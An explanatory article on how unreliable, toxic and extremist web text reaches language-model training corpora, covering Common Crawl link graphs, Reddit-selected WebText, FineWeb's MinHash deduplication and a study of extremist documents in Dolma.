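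Burns argues that highly ranked sites get more weight in AI training data because Common Crawl's crawler visits them more often and they appear in more monthly archives. This is only partly convincing, because deduplication removes most of the repeat captures. Common Crawl also notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. A higher rank increases a site's weight mainly because the crawler collects more of its distinct pages. Common Crawl saw this with its own website, whose rank and number of pages in the crawler's database both rose as the site grew more popular.

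### Who links to unreliable news sites

If a few websites supplied most of the links to harmful sites, a crawler might collect less of the material by ignoring those links. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024), in *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, tested a version of this idea for search engines. They started with 3,211 news sites whose reliability labels came mostly from the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check. About two thirds were labelled "reliable", and the rest "mixed" or "unreliable". They then used data from the link-data company Ahrefs to find the ten domains that linked most often to each site, which gave them 12,351 linking domains.

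Among these domains, Carragher and colleagues looked for "link schemes", sites whose owners publish hundreds of thousands of links to push other sites up the search results. The links often appear in long lists with almost no other content. The researchers took a random fifth of the unreliable sites and identified 250 domains that had sent at least 100,000 links to that sample, reaching at least two sites in it.

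They then estimated how search traffic would change if search engines ignored every link from the 250 domains. In their model, a news site's search traffic is proportional to the number of links it receives raised to the power of 0.42, with the site's size and outgoing links held constant. Removing the links cut predicted traffic by 35% for unreliable sites and by 11% for reliable ones.

Based on these figures, the 250 domains supplied roughly a third to two thirds of the average unreliable site's links in this data, compared with a tenth to a quarter for the average reliable site. The range for unreliable sites depends on how the lost links were distributed. If every unreliable site had lost the same share of its links, that share would have to be about 64% to produce a 35% fall in traffic. If some had lost all their links and others none, the average loss would be about 35%.

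That concentration is high for 2% of the linking domains, partly because Carragher and colleagues picked the 250 domains for linking heavily to unreliable sites. The figure also counts every link separately, whereas Common Crawl's graph records only whether one domain links to another. If a domain in a link scheme links to a news site 100,000 times, that appears in the graph as one link.

### Cutting links in Common Crawl's graph

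Carragher and colleagues repeated the test on a 2023 version of Common Crawl's graph, with 93.9 million domains and 1.6 billion links. Since this graph doesn't count repeated links, they redefined a link scheme as a domain that linked to at least 200 unreliable news sites. They extended the resulting list of domains with Anti-TrustRank, a method that follows links backwards from known spam sites to the domains that link to them. Then they deleted all links from the listed domains and recalculated every site's PageRank.

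For comparison, they also demoted the unreliable news sites directly by giving them no score at the start of the PageRank calculation. The table shows how much PageRank each group of news sites lost on average.

| Intervention | Unreliable | Mixed | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete links from link schemes | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Delete links from the extended list | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Demote unreliable news sites directly | 38% | 34% | 0% |

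Deleting the links had far less effect than demoting the sites, and it also affected many sites that had nothing to do with news. With the extended list, 2.8 million domains lost more than 10% of their PageRank and 1.3 million lost more than 20%, though about 85 million changed by less than 5%.

The makeup of the extended list helps explain the side effects. Of the ten domains with the highest Anti-TrustRank scores, seven sold link-building services, and six of those belonged to a single network. The other three were blogspot.com, wordpress.com and wikipedia.org. Wikipedia normally marks its outgoing links so that search engines will ignore them, but Common Crawl's public graph counts them anyway. Most of what these three sites link to is harmless, so blocking their links would be like blocking all of Tumblr.

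Carragher and colleagues measured PageRank, so their results don't show how many pages Common Crawl would have stopped collecting. Deleting a link farm's links should matter even less under harmonic centrality, because a farm site that nobody links to adds only 1 to its target's score. Deleting Wikipedia's links could matter more, but only for sites that no other hub links to. Even a site that fell to the bottom of the ranking would keep its limit of 1,000 addresses, which is plenty for a small publisher.

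### Can links identify unreliable sites?

Links could still help decide which sites to block if unreliable sites sit in recognisable parts of the link graph. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with monthly Common Crawl graphs for October to December 2024, each covering 45 to 51 million domains. The paper mentions two narrower earlier studies by Hans Hanley, Deepak Kumar and Zakir Durumeric, whose graphs covered only websites with links to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

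One test used 11,520 news domains that experts had rated for credibility, on a combined scale from 0 to 1. Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict the ratings of domains the models hadn't seen. The average errors for December were:

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same average rating for every site) | 0.167 |
| Links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text, over three months | 0.107 |

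Links alone reduced the error by about a quarter, so they carry some information about a site's credibility. The links-only model did best when it included sites three links away as well as immediate neighbours. But the text was more informative, and a corpus builder who has crawled a site already has its text.

In a second test, the models sorted domains into reliable and unreliable. The links-only model was right 69% of the time in December, and the best combined model 85%. This test is weak evidence about news or propaganda, though, because about 98% of the labels came from collections of phishing sites, which impersonate other sites to steal information such as passwords. A combined model trained only on the misinformation labels was right 47% of the time on the full test set.

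A links-only model trained on October's graph was also much less accurate on November's, where it was right 47.5% of the time, compared with 73% on October's. Only 19% of all the links appeared in all three months. Some must have disappeared from the web, but Common Crawl also samples different pages each month, so a link can drop out of the graph while it is still online. Either way, anyone who used the graph to list suspicious sites would have to keep updating the list. Kondrup and colleagues didn't test what would happen if a crawler ignored links from such sites.

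### WebText, a corpus that Reddit users chose

GPT-2's corpus, WebText, relied on links much more directly. OpenAI collected the pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Users raise a post's score by voting for it, so OpenAI used the score as an easily available sign that people had found a page worth reading. WebText contained about 8 million documents. OpenAI didn't release it, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open copy, OpenWebText, by the same method.

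In both corpora, a Reddit post works like a reshare. It links to a page on another website, usually written by someone other than the poster, and voters decide whether that page enters the corpus.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) traced documents in both corpora to the subreddits (Reddit's separate communities) where users had posted them. OpenWebText keeps each document's web address, which the researchers looked up in public archives of Reddit posts. WebText, GPT-2's training data, has no addresses, so they could trace only the documents that also appeared in OpenWebText, of which they found at least 2.3 million. All their counts are therefore minimums.

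At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, or 3%, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined. A quarantined subreddit stays online, but Reddit restricts access to it. At least 63,000 of these documents were also in GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 trained on at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and at least 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

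One subreddit, r/The_Donald, had shared nearly two thirds of the documents that Gehman and colleagues traced to banned or quarantined communities. The pages were on other websites, so a blocklist of host domains wouldn't include the subreddit. A corpus builder who left out every link posted there would still have collected any page that had also received enough votes in another subreddit. The figures don't show how many of the 40,000 pages had no other route into the corpus.

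OpenAI excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits, but the 40,000 documents still got in. Reddit's own bans and quarantines wouldn't necessarily have been a better guide, since a community can share links for years before Reddit acts against it.

### How much toxic text came through those subreddits

Gehman and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. When they checked 100 documents by hand, they agreed with the classifier 88% of the time. However, the classifier has a known tendency to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of texts that mention minorities.

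By this measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText and 4.3% of WebText was toxic. It is unclear from these figures whether OpenAI's list of excluded subreddits reduced the toxic text in WebText, because the two corpora cover different periods. WebText also scored slightly lower on two related measures, threats (4.2% against 5.5%) and attacks on people's identity (5.0% against 5.5%). Measuring the list's effect would require comparing the same links with and without the exclusions.

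Documents from banned and quarantined subreddits were toxic much more often than the rest. Gehman and colleagues didn't report what share of all toxic documents came through these subreddits, but their other figures limit what it could plausibly be. If 2.1% of OpenWebText's 8 million documents were toxic, that is about 168,000. For these subreddits to have supplied half of them, about 84,000 of the subreddits' 212,000 documents, or 40%, would have to be toxic, which is 19 times the corpus average. If the subreddits' documents were toxic three times as often as average, they would account for only about 8% of all toxic documents.

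Most of the toxic text therefore probably came through ordinary subreddits. Excluding every subreddit that Reddit later sanctioned would have removed some of the worst material, but might well have left more than nine tenths of the toxic documents in place.

There is a similar gap for unreliable news. At least 272,000 of the documents in both corpora, or 12%, came from news sites that raters had judged to be of low or mixed reliability. Even if all 63,000 documents from sanctioned subreddits had come from these sites, they would make up less than a quarter of the 272,000. A list of host domains would therefore have caught far more of this material than a list of subreddits. The domain list would have been a weaker filter for toxicity. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents, but the correlation was moderate (−0.35).

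### What replaced WebText

Filtering by Reddit's votes didn't provide enough text for larger models, which needed more than Reddit users had linked to. The votes also reflected the tastes of a particular group. Gehman and colleagues pointed out that Reddit's users were disproportionately male, and asked who gets to decide whose writing a model learns from.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an expanded version of WebText and a much larger amount of text from Common Crawl. It chose among the Common Crawl pages using a classifier trained to recognise text that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. Reddit's votes therefore influenced the selection even of pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

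Later builders have mostly kept the classifier but changed the examples it learns from. In the Hindi pipeline described earlier, a language model rates each text for educational value, so a page doesn't need a link from Reddit. But DataComp-LM, an open project from 2024, still trained its quality classifier partly on highly rated Reddit posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit users wrote these posts themselves, whereas WebText consisted of pages they had linked to.

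For many commercial models, outsiders can't tell whether Reddit's votes still help select the training data. Baack found that OpenAI published nothing about the training data for GPT-4, and that Meta published nothing about the data for Llama 2. Where a classifier does learn from pages that Reddit users chose, excluding a subreddit such as r/The_Donald would remove its pages from the examples but leave similar pages in the crawl. The classifier might still keep those, depending on what it had learned from the other examples.

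## FineWeb: what deduplication does to reshared copies

Links affect which pages a crawler collects. Deduplication then removes most reposted copies, but how many remain depends on how closely they match and when the crawler collected them.

FineWeb is useful for checking this because its builders published their settings and failed experiments. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released it in 2024. It contains 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they deduplicated the pages that passed a blocklist of adult sites and some basic filters.

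### How MinHash finds near-copies

Identical texts are easy to find, but a repost usually differs slightly from the original, for example in its header or date. FineWeb's builders used MinHash, a 1997 method that finds near-copies without comparing every pair of pages.

The software first splits each page into overlapping five-word sequences. "The mayor closed the bridge on Monday" contains three, starting at "the", "mayor" and "closed". The overlap *s* between two pages is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in at least one of them. Identical pages have an overlap of 1.

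A hash function then turns each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same sequence. The software keeps only the lowest number from each page. Each sequence in two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number across both. The pages share a lowest number only if the sequence that produced it appears in both, which happens with probability *s*.

One such comparison is too noisy to be useful. FineWeb's builders therefore used 112 hash functions, which give each page 112 numbers, and split these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance that all eight agree in a given group is s⁸, so the chance that this fails in all 14 groups is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. The chance of a match is therefore

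P(s) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

At an overlap of 0.9, this is over 99%. It falls to 77% at 0.75 and 5% at 0.5. As an example, here is what it means for a 1,000-word post that other websites reuse in different ways:

| What the other page contains | Overlap | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| The whole post and nothing else | 1 | 100% |
| The whole post and 110 words of header and footer | 0.9 | Over 99% |
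| The whole post and 330 words of comments | 0.75 | 77% |
| The whole post and 1,000 words of comments | 0.5 | 5% |
| The post with one word in ten replaced at random | 0.42 | 1.3% |
| A 200-word quotation in a 1,000-word article | 0.11 | About 3 in 10 million |
| A thorough paraphrase or a translation | Near 0 | Near 0 |

MinHash misses most copies with long comments, even though those copies contain every word of the post. Dataset builders can avoid this by leaving comments out when they extract the text, as *RefinedGAW* (2026) did for a corpus of German academic websites.

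Light rewording lowers the overlap a lot because each replaced word changes up to five sequences. If someone replaces one word in ten at random, only about 59% of the sequences stay the same. Each page then has sequences that the other lacks, which brings the overlap down to 0.42.

The software also never compares an article with its translations. FineWeb keeps only English pages, but its multilingual successor, *FineWeb2* (2025), deduplicates each language separately. An article that appears in 20 languages could therefore leave 20 documents in the corpus.

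### When matches form a chain

MinHash can miss most pairs of copies and still remove most copies, because FineWeb chains the matches together. If pages A and B both match page C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. The software then keeps one page at random from each cluster.

Suppose 50 people repost a text in turn, each slightly changing the previous version, so that neighbouring versions have an overlap of 0.9. The first and last versions may have almost nothing in common. But each version almost certainly matches the next, so all 50 will probably end up in one cluster, from which deduplication keeps only one document.

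Chaining works less well when each page copies the same original and adds different text. Suppose 500 websites copy a 1,000-word post and each adds 500 words of its own. Any two of these pages have an overlap of about 0.5, so only 5% of pairs match directly. Each page has an overlap of two thirds with the original, so it has a 43% chance of matching the original. If the original is in the same snapshot, about 210 of the 500 pages join its cluster and the other 290 or so are kept.

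More copies of this kind wouldn't help deduplication catch the remaining ones. These pages have only the original post in common, so a page that doesn't match the original can't match the others either.

Chaining can also join pages that have little in common except boilerplate, the standard text that websites repeat across pages. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Zyphra that avoids chaining for this reason. The system removes a page only if it directly matches an earlier one, so two versions linked only through a later page can both remain in the data.

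The largest duplicate clusters tend to be boilerplate rather than articles or posts that people chose to copy. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), the eight largest clusters found while building that corpus each covered hundreds of thousands of documents, and one was text generated by a WordPress plug-in. *CMASS* (2026) found mostly boilerplate and failed text extractions in the largest groups of identical documents left in another corpus, ClimbMix. A high removal rate is therefore weak evidence that people reposted a lot of writing.

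Reposting matters more in news than on the web in general. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that 13.6% of the documents in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, were near-duplicates, compared with 3% in C4, a general web corpus. Many of the news duplicates were the same article on several websites.

### One copy per snapshot

FineWeb's builders deduplicated each of the 96 snapshots separately. A page that stays online unchanged can therefore survive once in every snapshot that includes it. An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that Common Crawl archived 17 times could have up to 17 copies in FineWeb, if each capture was in a different snapshot.

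*Zyda-2* (2024), a corpus that draws on an educational subset of FineWeb, provides some evidence that this happens. Its builders searched the subset for duplicates across all snapshots and found that the number of duplicate clusters fell sharply above about 100 copies per cluster, close to the number of snapshots. They thought this was most likely because FineWeb's builders had removed duplicates only within each snapshot.

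A crawler that returns to the same pages can collect many copies of the same text. *RefinedGAW* started with 786 million extracted documents and found only 111 million different texts, of which 32% appeared in at least two crawls. After deduplicating each FineWeb snapshot, Penedo and colleagues tried keeping only one page per web address, which removed 71.5% of the remaining tokens. Some of those pages must have changed between visits, but the figure suggests that most of the repetition left in FineWeb comes from return visits rather than from reposts on other websites.

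Each time a crawler returns to a page, it can copy the same text again without anyone resharing it, which has no close equivalent on a social network. These repeat visits give more weight to a hateful essay that stays on a neglected website for ten years than to one that a platform deletes after a week, even if the second had far more readers.

### Deduplicating across all snapshots

Penedo and colleagues originally planned to remove duplicates across all 96 snapshots. They worked backwards from the most recent one, removing any page that matched one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in the whole corpus, compared with 20 trillion when they deduplicated each snapshot separately.

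To compare the two versions, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on samples of 350 billion tokens and tested them on questions about general knowledge and common sense. The model trained on the smaller corpus did only slightly better than one trained on text that hadn't been deduplicated, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb. The model trained on the version deduplicated separately within each snapshot matched the RefinedWeb model.

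Penedo and colleagues then looked at one snapshot from 2013. They trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that deduplication had kept, and another on text it had removed, after deduplicating that text on its own. The model trained on the removed text did better. In the samples they read, the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

The text of the removed pages was still in the corpus, because each matched a page that the researchers had kept from a later snapshot. But deduplication changed how much weight that text had. Suppose a good article appears in 50 snapshots, and 50 junk pages appear in one snapshot each. Deduplicating across snapshots takes the article from 50 of 100 documents to 1 of 51. Pages that stay online for years seem to be better on average than pages that appear only once, so counting each page once lowered the quality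 of the mix.

The experiment may understate the harm from repetition. A sample of 350 billion tokens is under 2% of the 20-trillion-token corpus, so a page with 96 copies would appear in the sample less than twice on average. A model trained on the whole corpus would be trained on all 96 copies. Penedo and colleagues also found in a simulation that nearly all the repetition disappeared in small samples. They measured only benchmark scores, so the results don't show whether repeated copies of harmful pages affect what a model writes.

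### What later builders kept and changed

Several later corpora use FineWeb's matching rule. *FineWeb2* and *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian corpus, keep the five-word sequences and the 14 groups of eight. *Olmo 3* used FineWeb's settings to deduplicate academic PDFs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) instead used three-word sequences and 16 groups of four. That rule flags many more pairs, so *SomaliWeb v1* also calculated the true overlap of each flagged pair and required at least 0.8.

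The Armenian team ran a second program that used the same groups but split text by characters instead of words. The two programs made the same keep-or-remove decision for 99.2% of documents. Clusters that only one program found had a median overlap of 0.62, a level at which a match depends largely on chance.

Fewer builders have kept the rule of deduplicating each snapshot separately. Olmo 3's builders removed identical pages across all their snapshots, and Zyphra compares each new release with everything it has already processed. But splitting the work into parts can still leave many copies behind. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a reproduction of RefinedWeb deduplicated in 16 separate parts. Running MinHash on the whole result flagged another 45% of the documents for removal.

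FineWeb2 deduplicated across all snapshots and then restored some of the repetition, a step it calls "rehydration". It recorded how many pages had been in each cluster of duplicates and checked how often its quality filters rejected pages from clusters of each size. In French, the filters rejected pages with no copies and the most heavily copied pages more often than average. FineWeb2 gave pages from the cluster sizes with the lowest rejection rate a weight of 10, so a model would train on each of them ten times. Models trained this way generally did better.

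This partly restores the effect of resharing. The count includes both reposts on other websites and return visits by the crawler, so a harmful text reposted a moderate number of times could get up to ten times the weight of an uncopied one. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, offers similar optional weights that rise with the number of copies, with a cap for very large clusters. Olmo 3 and Beam instead repeat pages based on their quality scores, so the number of reposts doesn't directly affect a page's weight.

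Olmo 3 also used a method that can remove some of the copies MinHash misses. It searched for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 words, and removed the repeats but left at least one occurrence of each passage. This cut the corpus by 14%. The method can remove a long quotation from an article, or a copied post that is followed by a thousand words of comments. But Olmo 3 searched 57 parts of the corpus separately, so a passage could survive once in each part.

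*CuraWeb* adds a step that compares documents by meaning. A model converts each document into a list of numbers, and the software removes documents whose numbers are close to those of enough other documents. This removed 19% of the documents that MinHash had left. It could catch some paraphrases, but the main kinds of repetition *CuraWeb* reports are recrawled pages and pages made from templates, such as salary calculators for different states. The false-positive rate is 28% even in the highest band of similarity.

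### What surviving copies do to a model

Early research on repetition focused on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training text nearly word for word. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that more than 1% of their model's unprompted output was copied from its training data. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages a tenth as often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that how often models reproduce a passage grows faster than the number of copies. Models reproduced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

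Both results suggest that removing exact copies of a harmful text makes a model much less likely to recite it. Newer work shows that near-copies matter too. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) inserted artificial passages of 100 tokens, along with altered versions of each, into the training data of four small models. They tested how well they could tell from a model's predictions whether it had trained on the original passage, and compared the effect of the altered versions with that of exact copies.

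In the models with reported figures, a version with 10% of its tokens replaced had at least 60% of the effect of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, it still had 13% to 19%. Paraphrases written by other language models had 13% to 34%, and the effect was larger when they kept more of the original wording.

The MinHash formula gives a page with one word in ten replaced a 1.3% chance of matching the original. A corpus could therefore keep nearly all of ten such versions, which together might reinforce the original wording about as much as six exact copies. This comparison is rough because Shilov and colleagues changed tokens in short passages, while FineWeb's builders compared whole pages by words.

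Shilov and colleagues also found many near-copies in SlimPajama, a real corpus whose builders had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times and estimated that each also had about 4,000 slightly altered versions. They deliberately chose unusual passages, and some of the repetition came from templated text, such as Wikipedia articles about French towns. The result shows that document-level deduplication can leave a lot of repeated wording, but it doesn't show how much of that wording is harmful.

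Paraphrases do little to help a model memorise the original's wording, but a hundred articles that make the same false claim in different words could still teach the model the claim. These experiments didn't test whether that happens.

### Copying, rewording and writing more

Deduplication reduces the effect of the kind of resharing that mattered most on Tumblr, where people passed on the same post unchanged. Word-for-word reposts can keep an essay online after the original disappears, but they don't multiply its weight within a FineWeb snapshot.

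Rewording a text largely prevents deduplication from removing its copies. Someone who rewrites an essay for each of a thousand websites can leave close to a thousand documents, as long as the versions don't form a chain of close matches. State news that many newspapers print with small edits falls between exact copies and full rewrites, and how many versions remain depends on how much each newspaper changes or adds. Rewriting used to take a lot of work, but someone with a language model can now produce a thousand versions with little effort.

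Deduplication also doesn't reduce the output of a producer who writes many different texts. Suppose one person writes an essay that 999 other websites repost, and another writes 1,000 different essays that nobody reposts. Each accounts for 1,000 pages in the crawl. Deduplication within one snapshot leaves one document from the first person and all 1,000 from the second. The first person would probably matter more on a social network because of the larger audience, but the second wrote nearly all the documents left in the corpus. Deduplication can therefore increase one producer's share of the harmful text even while it removes almost half of the pages.

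## C4 and Dolma: which websites extremist text comes from

Calculating R(k) for a real corpus requires finding its harmful documents and recording which website each came from. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, did this on a small scale for extremist writing in Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. They confirmed 16 extremist or hateful texts by close reading and report that each came from a different domain. This is good evidence that a handful of websites don't supply most of the material, but 16 texts are too few to show whether a blocklist of a thousand sites would catch most of it.

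*Dolma* (2024) introduces a corpus of about 4.4 billion documents. About 3.7 billion are web pages from 25 Common Crawl snapshots, and most of the rest are Reddit posts and computer code. The builders had already filtered the web pages for hate speech with a small classifier trained on a public collection of toxic comments. The classifier scored each sentence separately, and the builders removed those that scored above a threshold.

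Dolma's developers tested a strict threshold for this classifier and for a similar one that detects sexual content. The strict threshold removed 29% to 35% of the text, and a model trained on the remainder generally did better on benchmarks. But they chose a looser threshold, which removed only 5.5% to 7.3%, because they needed enough text for a corpus of two to three trillion tokens. Any extremist web page still in Dolma has therefore passed a lenient content filter.

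### Searching 200,000 documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis drew a random sample of 200,000 documents and asked language models whether each was extremist. Experts disagree about what counts as extremism, so they tried three definitions:

- The British government's definition covers promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy, or to make it easier for others to do either.
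- The researcher J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can't succeed or survive without hostile action against another group.
- The terrorism scholar Alex Schmid describes political expression outside the mainstream that is intolerant and antidemocratic, and that prefers violence to persuasion.

Four mid-sized models classified every document under each of the three definitions separately, then again with a combined prompt to flag text that met any of them. A consistent model should flag more documents with the combined prompt than with any single definition, but Llama 3.3 flagged 1,262 with the combined prompt and 1,356 under Berger's definition alone.

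OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked everything the four models had flagged. The table shows the results for the combined prompt.

| Model | Documents flagged | Confirmed by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,262 | 280 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 986 | 274 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 526 | 241 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 390 | 217 |

The models flagged very different numbers of documents, but the numbers confirmed on rechecking are much closer. GPT-4o mini did all the rechecking, so part of this agreement reflects how it classifies extremism.

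### Reading 30 of the texts

Ashley Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then closely read 30 texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. These were ten random texts for each definition. She read them three times on different days and sorted them as follows:

| What the text was | Number |
|---|---|
| Right-wing extremist | 9 |
| Left-wing extremist | 1 |
| Hate speech without extremist narratives | 6 |
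| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Political discussion from another region, with too little context to judge | 4 |
| Writing meant to make extreme ideas seem normal | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 |

Two of the right-wing texts openly called for violence. Another was a chat log full of racial slurs, so the hate-speech filter missed even some crude material. One of the news items reported that Afghan clerics had threatened violence over the release of a man who had converted to Christianity. A model can easily misclassify such an article as extremist because it quotes extremists at length.

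The definition used affected what the models found. Five of the ten texts for the British definition were extremist, and none were hate speech. The texts for Berger's definition, which centres on hostility between groups, included two extremist texts and four examples of hate speech.

### One document in 2,000

Of the 30 texts, 16 were extremist or hateful. Nikolaev and Mattheis applied that proportion, about half, to the roughly 200 confirmed documents and estimated that about 100 of the 200,000 were harmful in this way, or 1 in 2,000. They put the non-code part of Dolma at about 5 billion documents, which would imply 2.5 million harmful ones. Even if they had overcounted by a factor of ten, hundreds of thousands would remain.

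They describe the estimate as a lower bound because they had no good way to count the extremist texts that the models missed. Rereading all the rejected documents was impractical, and rereading a small sample would probably have turned up nothing because such texts are rare. Gemma 4 was also the most conservative of the four models.

However, the figure of 16 in 30 is uncertain. By a standard calculation, the true proportion could be anywhere from 36% to 70%, or about 80 to 150 harmful documents among Gemma's 217. The figure also depends on one person's judgement of which texts were extremist. If we leave out hate speech and count only the ten extremist texts, the rate falls to about 1 in 2,800.

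### Where the verified texts came from

Dolma records the web address of each page, so Nikolaev and Mattheis could look up the sources of the 16 texts. They list 15 domains and give the number of documents that each one supplied to the whole sample, harmful or not. Here are the domains grouped by type:

| Type of site | Domains | Documents among the 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White nationalist blogs and websites | 2 | 2 |
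| Other political and conspiracy blogs | 6 | 7 |
| Religious media, a think tank and a news-analysis site | 3 | 8 |
| Archives of leaked chats and of email newsletters | 2 | 3 |
| A parody encyclopedia | 1 | 2 |
| The website of a Philippine revolutionary movement | 1 | 1 |

A site on this list isn't necessarily extremist, because readers can leave hateful comments under an ordinary article. Nikolaev and Mattheis note that comments and message boards contributed more documents than openly extremist sites did. The two white nationalist sites are the kind of site that people compiling a blocklist would look for first, but each supplied only one document, so blocking both would have removed at most 2 of the estimated 100 harmful documents.

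The archive of leaked chats shows how different a text's host can be from its producer. Members of extremist groups wrote the messages privately on Discord, a chat service. To expose the groups, investigators later published the leaked messages on the open web, where a crawler could collect them for training data. Someone compiling a list of extremist websites would have no reason to include the archive, and blocking it would remove a resource for people who study extremism.

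Four of the 15 domains were individual blogs on large platforms, three on blogspot.com and one on wordpress.com. If a blocklist grouped sites by platform, blogspot.com would be the largest source. But blocking it would remove millions of unrelated blogs, the same problem as blocking all of Tumblr. Listing the three blogs separately would avoid this, but someone would have to find them first.

Nikolaev and Mattheis concluded that information about domains has only limited value for screening out harmful documents.

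### What 15 texts can rule out

The paper doesn't calculate how much concentration such a small sample could rule out, but a simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose that *D* domains supply all the harmful documents in equal numbers, and that the 15 texts with listed domains are independent random draws from those documents. The chance that all 15 come from different domains is then

P(D) = (1 − 1/D) × (1 − 2/D) × … × (1 − 14/D)

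The first text can come from any domain. The second must avoid one domain, the third must avoid two, and so on. For different numbers of domains, this gives:

| Domains supplying all harmful documents | Chance that 15 texts come from 15 domains |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.06% (6 in 10,000) |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 90% |

The result therefore all but rules out 20 equally productive domains, and it fits 100 or 1,000 easily.

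The number of documents from each domain provides a second test, which makes 50 domains look much less likely too. If the sample contained 100 harmful documents from 50 equally productive domains, the 15 listed domains would account for the 15 already identified and about 30% of the other 85, or roughly 40 in all. But they supplied only 23 documents of any kind. With 100 domains, we would expect about 28, and the gap between that and 23 could be chance. This test relies on the estimate of 100 harmful documents, so it would be weaker if the true number were much lower.

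Real websites contribute different numbers of harmful documents, and the sample could have missed a single large source. If one domain held a tenth of all the harmful documents, 15 random draws would miss it about 21% of the time. If it held a third, they would miss it about 0.2% of the time.

These calculations support Nikolaev and Mattheis's conclusion if "a few sources" means 20 or 50 websites, but not if it means a longer list. A developer could plausibly compile and check a list of a thousand domains, and this sample can't distinguish between 500 domains holding all the extremist text and 500,000 holding it. The right list would remove all of it if there are 500 domains, but if there are 500,000, blocking a thousand of average size would remove 0.2%.

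Looking up the domains of all the harmful texts in the sample, not just the 16 verified ones, would help show whether they come from few domains or many. If 1,000 domains contributed equally, 100 harmful texts would contain about five pairs from the same domain. If 100,000 domains did, there would probably be no such pairs.

### KiwiFarms

Nikolaev and Mattheis knew that Dolma contained pages from KiwiFarms, a forum whose users organise harassment campaigns. They checked the 200,000 documents for these pages and found five, which they thought showed that "at least some domain filtering was perhaps in order".

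KiwiFarms supplied five documents, more than any of the 15 listed domains. At the same rate, all of Dolma would contain around 100,000 KiwiFarms pages, although a count of five is too small for a precise estimate. Blocking the forum would be easy and would remove little that a developer wants to keep.

But blocking KiwiFarms would reduce the total only slightly. Even if all five pages were extremist or hateful, they would equal only about 5% of the estimated 100 harmful documents in the sample. Nikolaev and Mattheis didn't report how many of the five were. Blocking a short list of the most notorious sites can therefore be worthwhile but still leave almost all of the harmful material in place.

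### The missing jihadist texts

None of the 30 texts was jihadist, and only one news story concerned jihadist terrorism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because online platforms must follow strict rules about banned terrorist organisations, and most official lists of these organisations focus on jihadist groups. If platforms delete jihadist material quickly, a crawler has less of it to collect.

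This would be evidence for acting on a few sources, but using a different method from a website blocklist. Lists of banned organisations cover the producers of the material, wherever they publish it, and platforms can act before other people copy the posts. This approach would be harder to apply to the right-wing material in the sample, because much of it came from individual bloggers and commenters rather than organisations that a government could ban.

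But the evidence for this explanation is weak. If a fifth of the extremist texts in Dolma were jihadist, a random set of ten extremist texts would contain no jihadist texts about 11% of the time. Dolma also keeps only English text, so it leaves out anything written in Arabic. Nikolaev and Mattheis acknowledge that the result may also just reflect which websites the crawler happened to visit. At least one armed movement's propaganda did get in, since the Philippine website in the table belongs to the National Democratic Front, an alliance that includes the country's communist rebels.

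### C4 and its 15.7 million domains

Extremist text in Dolma may be spread across many websites partly because web text in general is. The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) counted 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4.

In 2023 the Washington Post published a ranking of C4's websites. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, by two of the newspaper's journalists, describes how they made it. The Allen Institute first gave them a list of the 1,000 largest domains, which they planned to sort by hand. When they found that these domains held only 8% of the tokens, they asked for the full list of 15.7 million domains.

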